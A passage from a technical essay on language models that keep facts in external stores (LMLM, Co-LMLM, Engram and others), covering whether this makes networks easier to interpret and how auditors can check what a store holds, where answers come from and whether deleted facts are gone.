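The first design can store only facts of the form "entity, relation, value". *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. The model writes a single marker instead of a text query, and the software uses the network's last hidden state at that position, a vector, as the query. It then finds the most similar stored vector and inserts the text stored with it.

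For example, when someone asked who wrote *Smoke*, the model opened a lookup, received "Lisa Unger" and repeated the name. A second lookup returned "author of contemporary fiction", and the model wrote "contemporary fiction author". In training, the returned text is often a paraphrase of the original, so the model learns to use a fact and not just repeat a string.

The training loss has two parts:

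L = L_NTP + 0.25·L_CL

L_NTP is the usual next-token loss without the text inside the lookups, as in the first design. L_CL, the contrastive loss, teaches the model to produce useful queries. For every marked fact, an annotator model writes a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The network computes one vector f at the start of the lookup and another vector q at the end of the question. Training pulls f towards its own question and away from the other questions in the batch:

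loss for one fact = −log [ exp(f·q/τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, including the right one, and τ is fixed at 0.07. L_CL is the average of this loss and the loss for the reverse task, finding the right fact for a given question.

Suppose the batch has three questions, and f has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct one, "When was Napoleon born?", 0.6 to "When was Mozart born?" and 0.5 to "Who was Napoleon's mother?" Dividing each similarity by 0.07 and exponentiating gives the correct question 93% of the total, for a loss of 0.07. If all three similarities were equal, its share would be 33% and the loss would be 1.10. To get a low loss, the network has to represent both the person and the kind of fact being looked up.

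The questions are used only during training. To build the store, the researchers run the trained model over the corpus and save its vector at the start of every marked fact, along with the fact's exact words and a link to the source document. The store resembles the one in kNN-LM, but has one entry per fact instead of one per token. This works because training pulls the vectors for the same fact towards nearly the same question. If two articles mention Napoleon's birth in different words, their vectors still end up close to each other.

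The Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries. Adding FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, brings it to 2.2 billion.

### Results with 360 million parameters

Feldman and colleagues compared models of the same size, all trained on Wikipedia. The LMLM in this table is their own improved version of the first design:

| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
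|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA, obscure subjects | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FActScore | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult factual questions. A Co-LMLM that also trained on web text answered 21.7% of them. Feldman and colleagues describe this score as in line with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models are far larger, though neither is current.

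The comparison is uneven because the benchmark measures what a model can answer from memory. The large models had to rely on their weights, while Co-LMLM could search Wikipedia. When Feldman and colleagues put four Wikipedia passages into the prompt of an ordinary 360-million-parameter model, its score rose from 1.3% to 15.3% without any special training. A fairer comparison would give the large models a search tool too.

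Giving an ordinary model passages in its prompt worked better than Co-LMLM on some tests. With passages, the ordinary model trained on web text scored 42.5% on TriviaQA and 86.4% on T-REx, while the matching Co-LMLM scored 36.9% and 54.5%. Co-LMLM did better on PopQA (50.6% against 33.9%). Accuracy alone is therefore not a decisive reason to prefer Co-LMLM. Its more distinctive potential advantage is that its weights don't hold a second copy of the facts in the database, as they do when developers add retrieval to a model already trained on those facts.

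### What remains with the store off

Feldman and colleagues turned the store off by making it practically impossible for the model to write the lookup markers, so it had to answer in plain text. They conclude from the large drop in accuracy that Co-LMLM "genuinely shifts factual knowledge" from the weights to the store.

The drop shows that the model depends on its store, but not how completely facts were kept out of its weights. A better test of that is to compare Co-LMLM with its store off to the ordinary model. On SimpleQA Verified, Co-LMLM answered about 7 questions out of 1,000 and the ordinary model about 3. On TriviaQA, they scored 6.0% and 7.5%. The ordinary model scored very low even though no facts were withheld from its training, so these tests can't show much about the effect of withholding them.

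The models trained on web text give a more informative comparison because the ordinary model scores high enough for a drop to be visible. It scored 18.6% on TriviaQA, while Co-LMLM scored 9.2% with its store off. This is good evidence that withholding facts reduces what the weights learn but doesn't eliminate it.

On T-REx, Co-LMLM kept 27.4% without its store, well over half of the ordinary model's 46.3%. There are several possible reasons:

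- **Guessing.** One T-REx item states that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian [blank], and the answer is "actor". A model can get this right without having heard of him.
- **Common knowledge.** The instructions for marking facts say to leave out anything an educated adult knows, and one of their examples is "Paris is the capital of France." A model that follows this policy is supposed to learn that fact in its weights.
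- **Missed facts.** In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the annotators missed 19 of 723 facts. That is only 2.6%, but at the same rate across the whole corpus, millions of facts would remain in the ordinary training text.
- **Leaks.** About 2% of the annotations in that check came with a question that gave away the answer or some later fact. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that such questions put knowledge into the weights.

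Some leftover knowledge may be unavoidable. Zhao and colleagues note that a model needs some facts just to write sensible queries.

The biography scores are harder to explain. With its store off, Co-LMLM had a FActScore of 18.7, nearly double the ordinary model's 10.0, so these scores can't simply be a sign of forgotten facts. The smaller version and the version trained on web text showed the same pattern.

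One possible explanation is that Co-LMLM becomes vague when it can't look anything up. "She was an American politician" is more likely to be true than a sentence with an exact date and constituency, and FActScore counts a vague true claim the same as a specific one. Another is that the ordinary model has learned to write dates and names without hedging even when its weights don't contain them, while Co-LMLM has had less training in this. Co-LMLM's weights may also hold more of the common facts about people, because training didn't use capacity on the rare ones. Counting the claims in each biography and reading a sample would help separate these explanations, but Feldman and colleagues don't report such a count for the runs with the store turned off.

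The pattern is less clear for the first design. Without the database, two of its four models had a higher FActScore than their ordinary counterparts and two had a lower one. The largest model's FActScore was 12.8, compared with 14.0 for its ordinary counterpart, and its T-REx score was 38.5, compared with 52.0.

The store-off test may also underestimate what the weights hold. These models have learned to open a lookup before stating a fact, so blocking the marker puts them in a situation they never trained for. A similar problem may have distorted the test of Engram. A stronger test would briefly train the store-off model on plain questions and answers, then ask it about other facts. If the scores rose much, the weights already held the knowledge. Outside researchers could try this, since they can download the web-trained model's weights from lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW* page on Hugging Face.

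Zhao and colleagues also looked for leftover knowledge by tracking how well a model could predict the values inside the lookups while it trained on the invented TOFU authors. The loss on those values fell quickly with ordinary training but stayed high when they were left out of the training loss. This supports the basic mechanism, but in the second case the model had no practice predicting anything in that position, so a high loss there doesn't prove that it couldn't state the fact elsewhere.

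*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a more drastic way to withhold facts, which replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training text. A model can't connect a birth date with Napoleon if it never sees his name. The software makes the same replacements in users' questions and restores the names afterwards. This should also stop the model from guessing a nationality from a name, which LMLMs can still do.

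### Where the lookups go wrong

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the web-trained model's PopQA answers, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of those, the model opened a lookup in the right place but received text that didn't contain the answer. In 12, it never looked up the fact it needed. In the remaining one, it received the right answer but didn't use it.

Some of the wrong retrievals are understandable. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved "Bob Woodward", who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about a novel by Jonathan Kellerman. Other retrievals matched the question only superficially. When asked about the director of the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer, then a photographic magazine in a later lookup for the same answer.

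Forcing a lookup before every answer is an easy way to address the missing lookups. It raised the web-trained model's scores from 36.9% to 43.3% on TriviaQA and from 21.7% to 27.6% on SimpleQA Verified. The gain on PopQA was smaller because forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

This pattern of errors is encouraging for an auditor because Co-LMLM's errors mostly happen before the text reaches the model, at a point where a log would record what the search returned. With kNN-LM, by contrast, Llama 3 failed on more than half of the questions even when the answers were in its datastore.

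### Readable queries or readable answers

In the first design, the log also records the query in words, so a reader can see that a search for "Ko Itakura, Joined Club Year" failed when it returned the name of a club. In Co-LMLM, the query is a vector. The log for *The Photo* contains the name of a cinematographer, but doesn't show whether the query was for a director, a photographer or something else.

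To measure the drawbacks of readable queries, Feldman and colleagues trained another model, LMLM-Asker, on the same annotated text, but had it write a question before each lookup. It was less accurate than Co-LMLM on every test, scoring 15.4% against 36.9% on TriviaQA and 43.2% against 50.6% on PopQA. Preparing each query also took 13 times as long. Some of the accuracy gap may come from the search rather than the wording, because LMLM-Asker used a separate, ready-made model to turn its questions into vectors, while Co-LMLM used its own trained model.

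An auditor might be able to recover some of the lost information by computing vectors for a list of likely questions and finding the one nearest to a given query. This could work because training places Co-LMLM's queries close to the vectors of matching questions. If the nearest question were "Who was the cinematographer of The Photo?", the query was probably for the wrong fact. Feldman and colleagues don't test this use, and the nearest question on a list is only a guess at what the vector represents.

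### Were earlier stores closed to inspection?

Feldman and colleagues say that the memory of earlier systems, including kNN-LM, RETRO, memory layers and Engram, "is not directly inspectable or editable". This is fair for memory layers and Engram, whose entries are vectors that people can't read and can edit only with an optimisation procedure. It is wrong for RETRO, whose entries are ordinary passages that an editor can correct without retraining, and too strong for kNN-LM if the operator keeps the source text.

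In their table of related work, Zhao and colleagues make the narrower claim that kNN-LM and RETRO don't support unlearning. That is much easier to defend, because in both designs the backbone also trained on the text in the store. SILO is the main exception to this overlap. Limited memory models add the ability to separate facts from language within a single sentence.

### The two designs and the five tests

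An LMLM entry is readable by itself, since "Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769" is a complete statement. A Co-LMLM entry may be just "August 15, 1769" with a vector, so a reader needs the source document to find out what happened on that date. An operator can list everything an LMLM store holds about Napoleon by filtering for his name, but with Co-LMLM the operator would have to find the source documents that discuss him.

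Both designs are *traceable*, and their traces are by far the shortest in this group because each lookup returns one entry. But a trace covers only what the model looked up. In another biography of Itakura, the model retrieved the name of a club, Groningen, and wrote that he moved there in August 2016, a date the lookup doesn't support.

The best evidence that database entries cause the model's answers comes from editing them. Zhao and colleagues changed facts in the database and asked questions that required several steps of reasoning, some of them about the changed facts. The 382-million-parameter LMLM got 69.6% right, compared with 61.8% for the best rival method, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. They describe the result as an upper bound because they had first trained the LMLM on over 5,000 similar questions and given it the benchmark's own set of facts as a database.

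Neither design is fully *complete*, although both come closer than RETRO or Atlas. An operator also can't rely on the model to decline to answer when an entry is missing. Zhao and colleagues argue that questions outside the database cause detectable lookup failures, and the software can record them. But the LMLM isn't trained in what to do after an "unknown" result, and Co-LMLM continues without a lookup if no entry is similar enough. Either model may then answer from its weights or make something up. Deleting an entry also doesn't remove other facts from which someone could infer it.

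Editing an LMLM means changing a line of text, or several lines if the same fact is stored under different relation names. Co-LMLM has an entry for every marked mention of a fact, so if an editor corrects one of twenty entries, the search may still return one of the nineteen uncorrected ones. Co-LMLM's keys also depend on the model's weights, so further training can make the whole index out of date. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it matters because developers almost always train a language model further before they release it.

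All of these results come from very small models. The largest model trained from scratch in this way has 382 million parameters, and none of the models trained this way were taught to follow instructions or reason at length. The tests mostly cover the kind of fact found in the first lines of a Wikipedia article. Co-LMLM can also store short descriptions, such as what an email protocol does. But explanations of why a war began, or skills such as solving an equation, stay in the weights because they have no single span of text to mark and withhold.

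## Whether the rest of the network becomes easier to interpret

A store can make facts readable, but the backbone still controls what the model looks up and what it does with the result. Some people hope that a backbone with fewer facts in it will also be easier to explain. Their argument has four premises:

1. Facts take up a large share of a language model's weights.
2. If a store holds the facts, a smaller network can do the rest.
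3. What remains in that network is general procedure, such as grammar and reasoning.
4. A small network of general procedures is easier to understand than a large one full of facts.

Most people who want such a network want it for efficiency or capability, so they care about the first two premises. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls it a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition, a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), he wanted it to run all the time on every personal computer. He also complained, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that what models have memorised interferes with their work. Coding models kept trying to replace a routine he had written for synchronising processors with the standard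 one from the internet. The software engineer Sean Goedecke likes the idea because a tiny model that looks facts up could run on hardware that can't run a strong model today.

Nathan Labenz makes the argument from interpretability in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire. He suggests that if developers started with a nearly pure reasoner and added facts later, its circuits (groups of components that together produce some behaviour) would be much easier to interpret. McGrath was not so sure, for reasons that concern the fourth premise.

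There is also a safety argument that doesn't depend on understanding the rest of the network. A model that has to fetch its facts leaves a record of what it is working on.

### How much of a network is facts?

A fact that can't be worked out from other facts takes up space, however well the network compresses everything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of the year an organisation was founded. If a model can only narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and picking one takes about 9 bits. A rule of grammar, by contrast, applies to any number of sentences. The paper uses a log-linear relationship between stored facts and parameter count to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

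This supports the view that larger models hold more facts, but it doesn't show what share of the weights the facts occupy. Other abilities may also use more weights in larger models.

Experiments that move facts out of a network are more informative. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, researchers at Apple combined a small "anchor" model with a large bank of extra feed-forward units. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 topic groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until there were four levels. In the main design, each group at the first three levels has its own block of units. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each of these levels and attaches the three matching blocks to the anchor. For an anchor of 160 million parameters, this adds 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion.

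As a control, they trained a "generic" block of the same size that is the same for every question. The table shows average scores on two sets of tests. The common-knowledge tests include reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, and the specific-knowledge tests include TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Model | Training tokens | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
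| 160M, no memory | 1.1 trillion | 45.9 | 34.1 |
| 160M, fetched blocks | 2.2 trillion | 48.7 | 40.3 |
| 410M, no memory | 1.1 trillion | 52.3 | 40.9 |
| 410M, no memory | 2.2 trillion | 53.2 | 41.1 |
| 410M, generic block | 2.2 trillion | 55.5 | 41.8 |
| 410M, fetched blocks | 2.2 trillion | 56.1 | 45.9 |

With fetched blocks, the smaller model nearly matches the 410M models on specific knowledge, but not on common knowledge. This is good evidence for the second premise for rare facts. The abilities behind the common-knowledge score seem to depend on parameters that are always present.

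The last three rows give a fair comparison of what the anchor itself learned, since all three models trained on the same number of tokens. The anchor trained with a memory bank does better on common knowledge, even with the generic block. The Apple researchers take this as preliminary evidence that rare knowledge moved into the bank and freed capacity in the anchor. But if rare knowledge had left the anchor, it should score lower on specific knowledge than the ordinary model, and it scores slightly higher (41.8 against 41.1). The generic block adds about 50 million parameters, which could hide a small loss, but the bank appears to have added knowledge to the system without removing much from the anchor.

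The system depends on its bank for some rare facts. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut the 410M model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements from 70% to 20%. But an auditor learns little from knowing which block the model used, because a group at the third level contains about 780,000 documents on average and its block consists of ordinary feed-forward units.

The anchor is also meant to keep common knowledge, so even a perfect division would leave many facts in it. The same is true of limited memory models.

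Adding a store doesn't necessarily make the backbone smaller. Engram-27B uses as many parameters for each token as the model it was compared with, and the limited memory models were as large as their ordinary counterparts. When a store frees some of the network's capacity, developers will often prefer to use it to make the network more capable, not smaller.

### Engram: the same work in fewer layers

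Cheng and colleagues tested whether Engram's phrase tables reduce the processing done by the backbone's early layers. They compared the internals of Engram-27B with those of MoE-27B, a mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

The first method, the logit lens, takes the vector at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a provisional prediction of the next token. The researchers measured how far it was from the model's actual prediction with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the final probability of a token y and q is the provisional one, a common form of the measure is

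D = Σ p(y)·log( p(y) / q(y) ), summed over all tokens y

Suppose the model's final prediction gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10%. If an early layer gives each of them 50%, the divergence is 0.37. If a later layer gives them 80% and 20%, it is 0.04. The models with Engram had a lower divergence than MoE-27B, especially in the early layers, so their predictions were close to their final form after fewer layers.

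The second method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares layers from two different networks. Their vectors can't be compared directly, because the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other. Instead, the researchers gave both networks the same text and took the vectors at the last token of each name. For one layer of each network, they made a table of how similar every pair of names was, then measured how well the two tables agreed:

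CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L) )

K and L are the two tables. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly they are associated, and the denominator rescales the result so that identical patterns score 1. The score rises if both layers place Napoleon near Wellington and far from Nintendo, even if the vectors look different.

For each layer of Engram-27B, Cheng and colleagues found the five most similar layers of MoE-27B and averaged their layer numbers, giving more weight to the more similar ones. By this measure, layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to about layer 12 of MoE-27B. They conclude that Engram is "functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth".

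That is a strong conclusion to draw from similarity alone, because two layers can group names the same way without doing the same computation. The test also used names, where a phrase lookup should help most, so the shift may be smaller for other words.

Engram may still make it somewhat easier to find out how the model recognises "Princess of Wales", because part of the recognition happens in a lookup with a known input. An ordinary model would spread that part over several layers of attention and experts.

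But an auditor may have more steps of reasoning to explain. Both models have 30 layers, so if Engram-27B has reached by layer 5 what MoE-27B reaches by layer 12, it has 25 layers left for further processing instead of 18. Its gains are larger on reasoning than on factual recall, which suggests that it uses the extra layers.

Neither method shows whether those steps are easy to follow. The logit lens shows when a prediction settles, but not how the network arrived at it. CKA can't distinguish a representation with cleanly separated features from one that mixes them across neurons, because rotating a layer's vectors so that every neuron becomes a mixture of all the others doesn't change the score.

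### Removing memorised material from a finished model

The third premise assumes that knowledge and general procedure can be separated. The Goodfire study *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how far they can be separated in the weights of an ordinary model.

The method relies on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. A direction the model needs for one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text, while a direction it uses for a general skill has moderate curvature for many texts.

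Suppose there are 1,000 texts. A specialised direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.1. A general direction has a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average is 2. Ranking directions by average curvature therefore puts the general ones at the top and the specialised ones at the bottom, without requiring a list of memorised passages.

Calculating the curvature exactly would be impossible for a model of this size, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, it works like this:

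1. Run the model over about 20 million tokens. Record the vectors that enter W and the gradients at its output, which show how a change in the output would affect the loss.
2. Find the main directions in each set, vⱼ for the inputs and uᵢ for the gradients, and the strength of each, μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of simple components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ. The approximate curvature of each component is λᵢ·μⱼ.
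4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the others to zero.

They edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. They chose the layers by checking which edits best suppressed a sample of memorised text. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept:

| Task | Share of original performance |
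|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit did some general damage too, since perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

The second row is encouraging for anyone building a backbone around a store, because a model can lose some of its own facts and still use the ones it finds in a passage.

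But the edit did not separate knowledge from skill. Most factual knowledge survived, but mathematical ability declined more than factual recall. In one problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, using the same words as the original model, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark hardly changed.

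Accuracy also fell unevenly across facts. It dropped by 78% on the chief executives of companies but changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city. The edit seems to separate what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, and each group contains both facts and skills.

Merullo and colleagues can't tell why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. In either case, a store of facts would not do the arithmetic, so the backbone would still need these specialised parts and an auditor would still have to explain them.

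The edited model is not a pure reasoner, and the researchers do not claim to have removed its memories completely. Suppressed material often comes back after further training. The edited matrices are as large as before, and the experiments measured what the model could still do, not whether it had become easier to understand.

In The Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath says that changing the training data is probably a better way to get a minimal reasoner than cutting up a finished model. One of his suggestions is to extract the facts from an article, place them before it, and leave them out of the training loss. The model would then learn to reason from facts in its context. This is close to what limited memory models do, although their results show that some facts still get into the weights.

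### What a backbone without facts still has to represent

Even if training kept every rare fact out of the weights, the backbone would still have to process text about the subjects of those facts. After Napoleon's birth date moves into a store, Napoleon is still one of the concepts that share the limited space in the backbone's vectors, so superposition may remain. A limited memory model, for example, may have to write a query about any of the millions of entities in its database.

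The model may not need a separate feature for each entity in the store. If the question mentions Napoleon, attention can copy his name into the query, so the model can look him up without already knowing who he is. But if the question is about "the emperor who died on Saint Helena", the model has to work out who that is before it can search for him. It also has to represent whatever the store returns. A store could therefore greatly reduce the number of associations in the weights without much reducing the number of features in the activations.

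The store also adds machinery that an auditor has to understand, such as RETRO's encoder and Engram's gates. In Co-LMLM, the queries are vectors, which are the least readable part of the system, and they were involved in most of the mistakes that Feldman and colleagues examined. The first limited memory model avoids much of this problem by writing its queries in words, but an auditor still can't tell from the words why the network chose them.

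McGrath has a different worry about the fourth premise. He suggests that "a giant thicket of logical entailments" might not be easy to interpret, because it would have so little meaning of its own to guide the reader. He says he has never seen such a network and finds it hard to predict.

The rest of the network may be hard to interpret, because researchers usually label a unit by the topic shared by the texts that activate it. This can work for a unit that responds to golf champions, but it works less well for a unit that helps to apply a rule, because the same rule may apply to golf, chemistry and tax law. Procedures may still have a simpler structure than facts, but researchers would need experiments to find it, because reading examples wouldn't be enough.

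### Sparsity made a small network readable, and size did not

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide some of the best evidence on what makes a small network legible. They trained 35 transformers with five layers each on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The models differ in the width of their feed-forward layers and in how many neurons those layers can use at once. In a sparse model, the layer computes

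MLP(x) = V_out·TopK( ReLU(V_in·x) )

V_in and V_out are weight matrices, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. TopK keeps the K largest results and sets the rest to zero. The main sparse model has 8,192 neurons per layer and uses at most 8 of them for each token.

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen neurons with the kind of automated test others had used on feed-forward units and autoencoder features. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each neuron and tested it on 20 new examples. Guessing would score 0.5.

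| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The smallest model has the lowest score, barely above chance. The intervals for the dense models overlap or touch, so their exact order is uncertain, but there is no sign that smaller networks are easier to read. The sparse model does far better than a dense one that predicts text equally well, and most of the improvement remains when the two have the same width.

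The dense models are also close to a test of whether storing fewer facts makes a network easier to interpret, because they were trained on children's stories, which contain hardly any encyclopedic facts. These models have no birth dates or company executives to store, yet their neurons are still hard to describe. Having few facts is therefore not enough to make a network legible, at least at this size. It might still help, but Korznikov and colleagues did not train a matching model on text full of facts for comparison.

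They also trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the readable sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, but each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to a mixture of body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns.

This suggests that a developer who moves facts into a store and then shrinks the backbone may gain nothing in interpretability, because the network has less to represent but also less room to represent it. For interpretability, it makes more sense to leave the backbone wide and limit how many neurons it can use at once. In these experiments, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss.

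Readable neurons also made it possible to find small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. The researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that could produce this prediction, using two measures:

faithfulness = P(eat) with only the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) without the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model

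A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. Some of its neurons respond to words such as "something", one represents hunger, and others promote verbs or the word "eat". In another test on 15 prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median circuit size was 12 neurons.

A completeness of 0.2 means that "eat" keeps a fifth of its probability without these neurons, so the circuit only partly explains the prediction. The circuits also include only feed-forward neurons, so they leave out attention, which moves information between words. The model is tiny, and the researchers say it can't represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge. These results therefore don't show that a sparse network capable of difficult reasoning would be just as readable.

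The sparse layer is built much like a memory layer, so training might give a memory layer's slots clear meanings too. But a memory layer selects its slots differently, and the slots have to hold far more information. The automated test should also include an untrained sparse network, because untrained dense networks have scored surprisingly well on a similar test.

### An experiment that would decide the question

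None of the studies discussed so far compares the circuits of two matched models, one with an external store and one without. Cheng and colleagues compare whole layers, and Korznikov and colleagues compare neurons in models that have no store. A direct test would need to vary the facts, the store and the sparsity separately.

Researchers could start by generating simple texts about invented people, with their birthplaces, jobs and relatives. The number of different facts would range from a thousand to a million, while the sentence patterns and the total amount of text stayed the same. For each collection, they would train four models:

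| | Facts in the training loss | Facts withheld and placed in a store |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense feed-forward layers** | Ordinary model | Model with a store |
| **Sparse feed-forward layers** | Sparse model | Sparse model with a store |

All four models should have the same number of layers and be equally good at predicting text that contains no facts. Otherwise, their circuits could differ just because one model is better. A fifth model would serve as a control by looking up randomly chosen phrases instead of facts, because withholding any text from the loss changes what a model learns. Tests with the store turned off would check that the facts had stayed out of the weights.

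The main comparison would use tasks that need no stored facts, such as working out from a passage which of two people is older. For each model, the researchers would search for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a low completeness score. They would include attention heads in the search, since these probably play a large part in forming queries and copying answers. On factual questions, the circuit for a model with a store should include every component that forms the query or uses the result. Otherwise, the model would look simpler only because those components had been left out.

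If facts make the rest of a network harder to read, the ordinary model's circuits should grow as the number of facts rises, even on tasks that don't involve those facts. In the model with a store, the circuits should stay about the same size. If they grow there too, it is probably because the backbone still has to represent all the people it might be asked about. If the circuits stay the same size in both models, facts were not what made the network hard to read. The sparse models would show whether a store makes a network any easier to interpret when its neurons are already readable.

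A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so as a last step, researchers should give volunteers a description of each circuit and ask them to predict how the model will respond when someone changes the input or disables a component. If the volunteers predict the model with a store more accurately than the ordinary model, the backbone of the model with a store is easier to understand in a way that matters to an auditor.

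## What an audit of the store can and cannot establish

An auditor can learn useful things from a store even if the backbone stays opaque. In practice, auditors will probably want to know whether the model holds a particular fact, where an answer came from, and whether a deleted fact is really gone. The tests for these differ between text stores and stores of learned vectors, such as memory layers and Engram's tables.

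### Does the model hold a given fact?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a text store holds the fact that Maria Keller, an invented private person, has epilepsy. The auditor would search for her name, then for entries whose vectors are close to "What illness does Maria Keller have?", and read the results to see whether any entry states the diagnosis. If one does, the auditor can find out whether the model uses it by asking the model about her and checking the log of retrieved entries.

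If the searches find nothing, the auditor can conclude much less, because an entry may misspell her name or refer to her as "my sister". The backbone may also hold the fact, so the auditor needs to test the model with the store turned off as well.

Nobody can read the whole store. Reading nonstop at five seconds per entry, one person would need almost nine years for the 54.6 million facts of the first limited memory model, and about 350 years for Co-LMLM's 2.2 billion. Software can check every entry, for example to flag medical information, but only for what someone has told it to look for.

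A random sample can show that something is rare, but not that it is absent. If a share p of the entries contains medical information, a sample of n entries misses all of it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An auditor who reads 3,000 randomly chosen entries and finds no medical information can be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%. In a store of 2.2 billion entries, a share just under that limit would still amount to about two million entries.

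A store of vectors has no text to search. A memory layer returns k slots for any query, and Engram's hash functions return rows for any phrase, even one that never occurred in training, so the existence of rows for "Maria Keller" is no evidence that the model has stored anything about her. The auditor has to prompt the model. If it names the illness and was unlikely to have guessed it, the fact is stored somewhere in the model, and switching off the slots it used shows whether the answer depends on them. If it doesn't name the illness, the auditor knows only that those prompts failed, as with an ordinary model.

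### Where did an answer come from?

With a text store, the auditor can change "epilepsy" to "asthma" in the logged entries and run the prompt again. If the answer changes to "asthma", the model follows the entries, although its weights may also hold the original diagnosis. If the answer stays the same, it came from the weights or from an entry that the auditor didn't change.

Logs are especially useful when an answer is wrong. Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system for AI agents that keeps the original conversations and links every extracted fact to its source. A wrong answer can then have several distinguishable causes:

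- The store never received the information.
- The extracted fact differs from its source, for example in a date.
- A later correction didn't take effect.
- The search missed the right entry.
- The model received the right entry and still answered wrongly.

To tell these apart, the operator has to keep the source, the extracted fact, the retrieved text and the answer. Joshi developed the system himself, but the list applies to any text store.

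With a memory layer, the trace ends at a list of slot numbers, because the slots normally include no record of the documents that influenced them.

### Is a deleted fact really gone?

After a deletion, the auditor would repeat the searches and questions from before. A strict standard is that the system should now behave as if it had never held the fact. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) expresses this as a measure of leakage:

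Leak = I(X; S′)

Here X is the deleted content, S′ is the state of the memory after the deletion, and I is their mutual information, which is zero only if the state is statistically independent of the content. An auditor can't calculate the mutual information for a real system and must rely on a set of test questions, so a good score applies only to those questions.

A deleted fact can survive in a summary. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a single direct question recovered the deleted information in 68% of the test profiles when the assistant's memory also kept layered summaries. The tests recovered nothing from a flat memory. Systems that turn documents into a graph of people, things and relations have a similar problem, because one description may combine information from many documents. According to *Lightfoot* (2026), five such systems can delete a document, but none comes with a test that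 the resulting graph matches one built without it.

A fact can also survive because other entries imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, along with ordinary messages that reveal each secret only when combined. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a record of a dinner names the owner's spouse. Together, these messages connect the spouse to the contract.

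They call a set of messages sufficient if it implies the secret and no smaller part of it does. If D is the set of messages that state the secret outright, a deletion X works only if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

X must include every direct statement of the secret and at least one message from every sufficient set. If any two of the messages a, b and c together imply the secret, the operator has to delete two of the three, because deleting only one leaves a pair that still implies it.

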